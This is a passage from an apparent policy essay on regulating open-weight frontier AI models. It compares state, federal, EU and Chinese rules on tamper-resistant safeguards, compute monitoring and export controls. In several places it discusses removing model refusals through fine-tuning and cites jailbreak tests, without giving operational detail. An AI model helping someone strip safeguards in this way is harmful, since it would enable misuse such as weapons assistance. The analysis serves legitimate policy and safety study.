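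Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). An auditor could check a developer's claims about tamper resistance, but only if the developer had made any.

The EU combines the two measures more closely. Its AI Act excuses developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission and reduce the risks. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. They must also consider how they plan to release the model.

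In principle, a developer that publishes a very large model in Europe reports its training compute and also considers whether outsiders can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. But the Code sets no minimum for the resources such an attack should require, and the Commission relies on developers to report themselves. Meta, which released the Llama models, declined to sign the Code, and no Chinese laboratory was among the first signatories.

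### The federal drafts of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that Congress was considering at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison mentions no duty on cloud companies to report customers or on chip owners to register hardware, but it is only a short summary.

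The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention open weights. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. If the government knew how to measure resistance to fine-tuning, it could add that to the standards without another law.

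The draft also comes closest to controlling compute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies accept limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input. Evaluators working inside a company could check how much it used, but they would not be inside a company that had kept its training run secret. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. If algorithms improved threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, a 10²⁴ FLOP rebuild could become nearly nine times cheaper in that time.

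The act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems by mistake better than it fits tampering, because someone who removes a model's refusals and asks for help with a weapon intends the model to provide it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. OpenAI called for this kind of licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Approval before release suits open weights particularly well, because it comes at the last moment when anyone can still stop publication. Independent organisations would evaluate the models, and a regulator could have them try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, but licensing controls only the developers who apply for a licence.

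Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the July version requires a developer's framework to cover model-weight cybersecurity, among other subjects. It also gives the regulator 180 days to define a "substantial" modification of a model, which could determine when a fine-tuned model needs a new review. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version would also have created a public register of large frontier developers that disclosed their owners. The register would show who openly works at the frontier, but not who owns enough chips to copy an older model.

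The July version allowed the regulator to raise the compute threshold, while SB 1047 required a state agency to update its threshold every year. Raising the threshold as training runs grow keeps the rules focused on the largest companies, but a regulator trying to prevent rebuilding would need to lower it.

An earlier Senate bill, from the U.S. Congress that ended in January 2025, was broader in this respect. It proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing together.

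| Rule or proposal | Durable safeguards on published weights | Compute monitoring | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Implied by the duty of reasonable care | Cloud companies check large customers | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Not required | No duty on cloud companies | In force |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not required | No duty on cloud companies | Take effect in January 2027 |
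| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code mentions fine-tuning attacks | Developers report their own models | In force; Code is voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Possible through safety standards | Possible through limits on inputs | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Possible as a condition of approval | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Proposed |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding safety standards | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Proposed |

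State product liability law could give developers another reason to make safeguards last. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would treat frontier models as products. It would trace a harm through everyone who trained, fine-tuned, modified or released the model, except people whose part was too remote. Some changes that a release makes possible would not count as a "substantial alteration", so a developer might remain liable after someone else modified the model. A company that feared lawsuits might invest in tamper resistance, or it might stop publishing weights.

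### Exemptions for published weights

According to reports in August 2026, the Trump administration's review of frontier models before release does not apply to open-weight models. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, made a similar exception. It controlled exports of both advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights because officials judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

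The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. The EU's Code of Practice similarly waives its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one already available for download. SB 1047 might have had a comparable effect, because it did not count harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. An uncensored open model trained below the threshold could arguably have been such a source.

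These provisions apply the reasoning behind the from-scratch loophole, that protecting one model achieves little when an equivalent is freely available. They respond by relaxing the protection rather than trying to prevent the equivalent, so one company's unprotected release can reduce what the law requires of everyone else.

Export controls can have a much greater effect on closed models than on open ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 2026 order from the Commerce Department that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could access two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. A developer can't disable a model worldwide once its weights are published. Khawam argues that export controls can still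 help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

American export law generally does not cover technology that is already public. This could create a perverse incentive to publish models, because a company might need a licence to let foreigners use a model on its own servers, where it can monitor their use, but not to release the same model to everyone.

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). New open-source exports would still need a licence, though the process would be simplified. Licensing could let Chinese officials ask about safeguards before a laboratory publishes its weights, but nothing reported about the draft suggests that they would.

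### The case for open release

Advocates of open release worry that requiring durable safeguards would amount to a ban. Since nobody has published a safeguard that is hard to remove, a strict duty would leave developers of dangerous models no legal way to publish them. SB 1047 required only reasonable care, but a cautious company might still have decided that publishing was not worth the legal risk.

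This could also concentrate power in the few companies that can train and host the best closed models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) points out that any company with servers can offer an open model to its customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. They are also asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security.

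The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories accepting antitrust protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The proposal is meant to increase open release, but the evaluations would also be a natural place to test tamper resistance. Publishing older models on a schedule would also give defenders some time to prepare, if the delay were long enough.

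*The Open-Weight Paradox* also raises the concern that restrictions would push people towards running models without supervision. Someone who can't get an American open model from a reputable host may instead download a foreign one and run it where no host can notice even an obvious attempt at misuse.

Supporters of stricter duties answer that nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic, by contrast, could disable Fable 5 within days of releasing it. Supporters can also point out that duties like those in SB 1047 would apply only to the most expensive models and would not affect most open-source developers.

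The worry about a ban is justified if the law demands safeguards that nobody can remove, but much weaker if it requires only affordable precautions. O'Brien and colleagues found, for example, that filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining data adds very little to the cost of training. A developer could do this and still publish its weights. But the protection is modest, because an attack still takes little computing power.

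### When one developer stays outside the rules

A durable safeguard restricts access to a capability only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model without one. Suppose ten developers could each train a model with that capability, and each independently has a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of using a durable safeguard. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so even widespread compliance may not be enough.

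In practice, American safety law does not currently cover the leading open-weight developers. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October 2026. If Congress required durable safeguards only on American open models, an attacker could use GLM-5.3 instead. The requirement would add protection only where an American model was ahead, perhaps in a specialised field such as biology, and only until an unprotected model caught up.

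The institute's proposal might persuade ordinary businesses to switch to American models. It cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones, and many businesses would value better security. But attackers want the least protected model, so they would have no reason to switch. Better American models could therefore reduce accidental harm, but the most dangerous users could still use the Chinese ones.

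Compute monitoring does not solve this problem by itself, because Chinese laboratories already announce their models openly and an American authority lacks the power to require them to add a safeguard. The EU's law applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B both fall below its threshold for systemic risk.

American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can host Chinese models, and a law could require them to add filters or stop offering models with weak safeguards. This would affect customers who use the hosted models, but not people who download the weights.

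Chip export controls could slow the training of new models, since Chinese laboratories need many chips to stay near the frontier. But the controls are hard to enforce. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. The controls also don't affect models that are already public.

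China could use its proposed export licences to require safeguards from its own laboratories. It has some reason to do so, because terrorists could use an unprotected Chinese model against China as easily as against anyone else. But a laboratory that adopted a costly safeguard alone could lose users to an American or European competitor, so each government might wait for the others. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would avoid this by binding both the United States and China, but it relies on limiting training and fine-tuning, not on making weights tamper-resistant.
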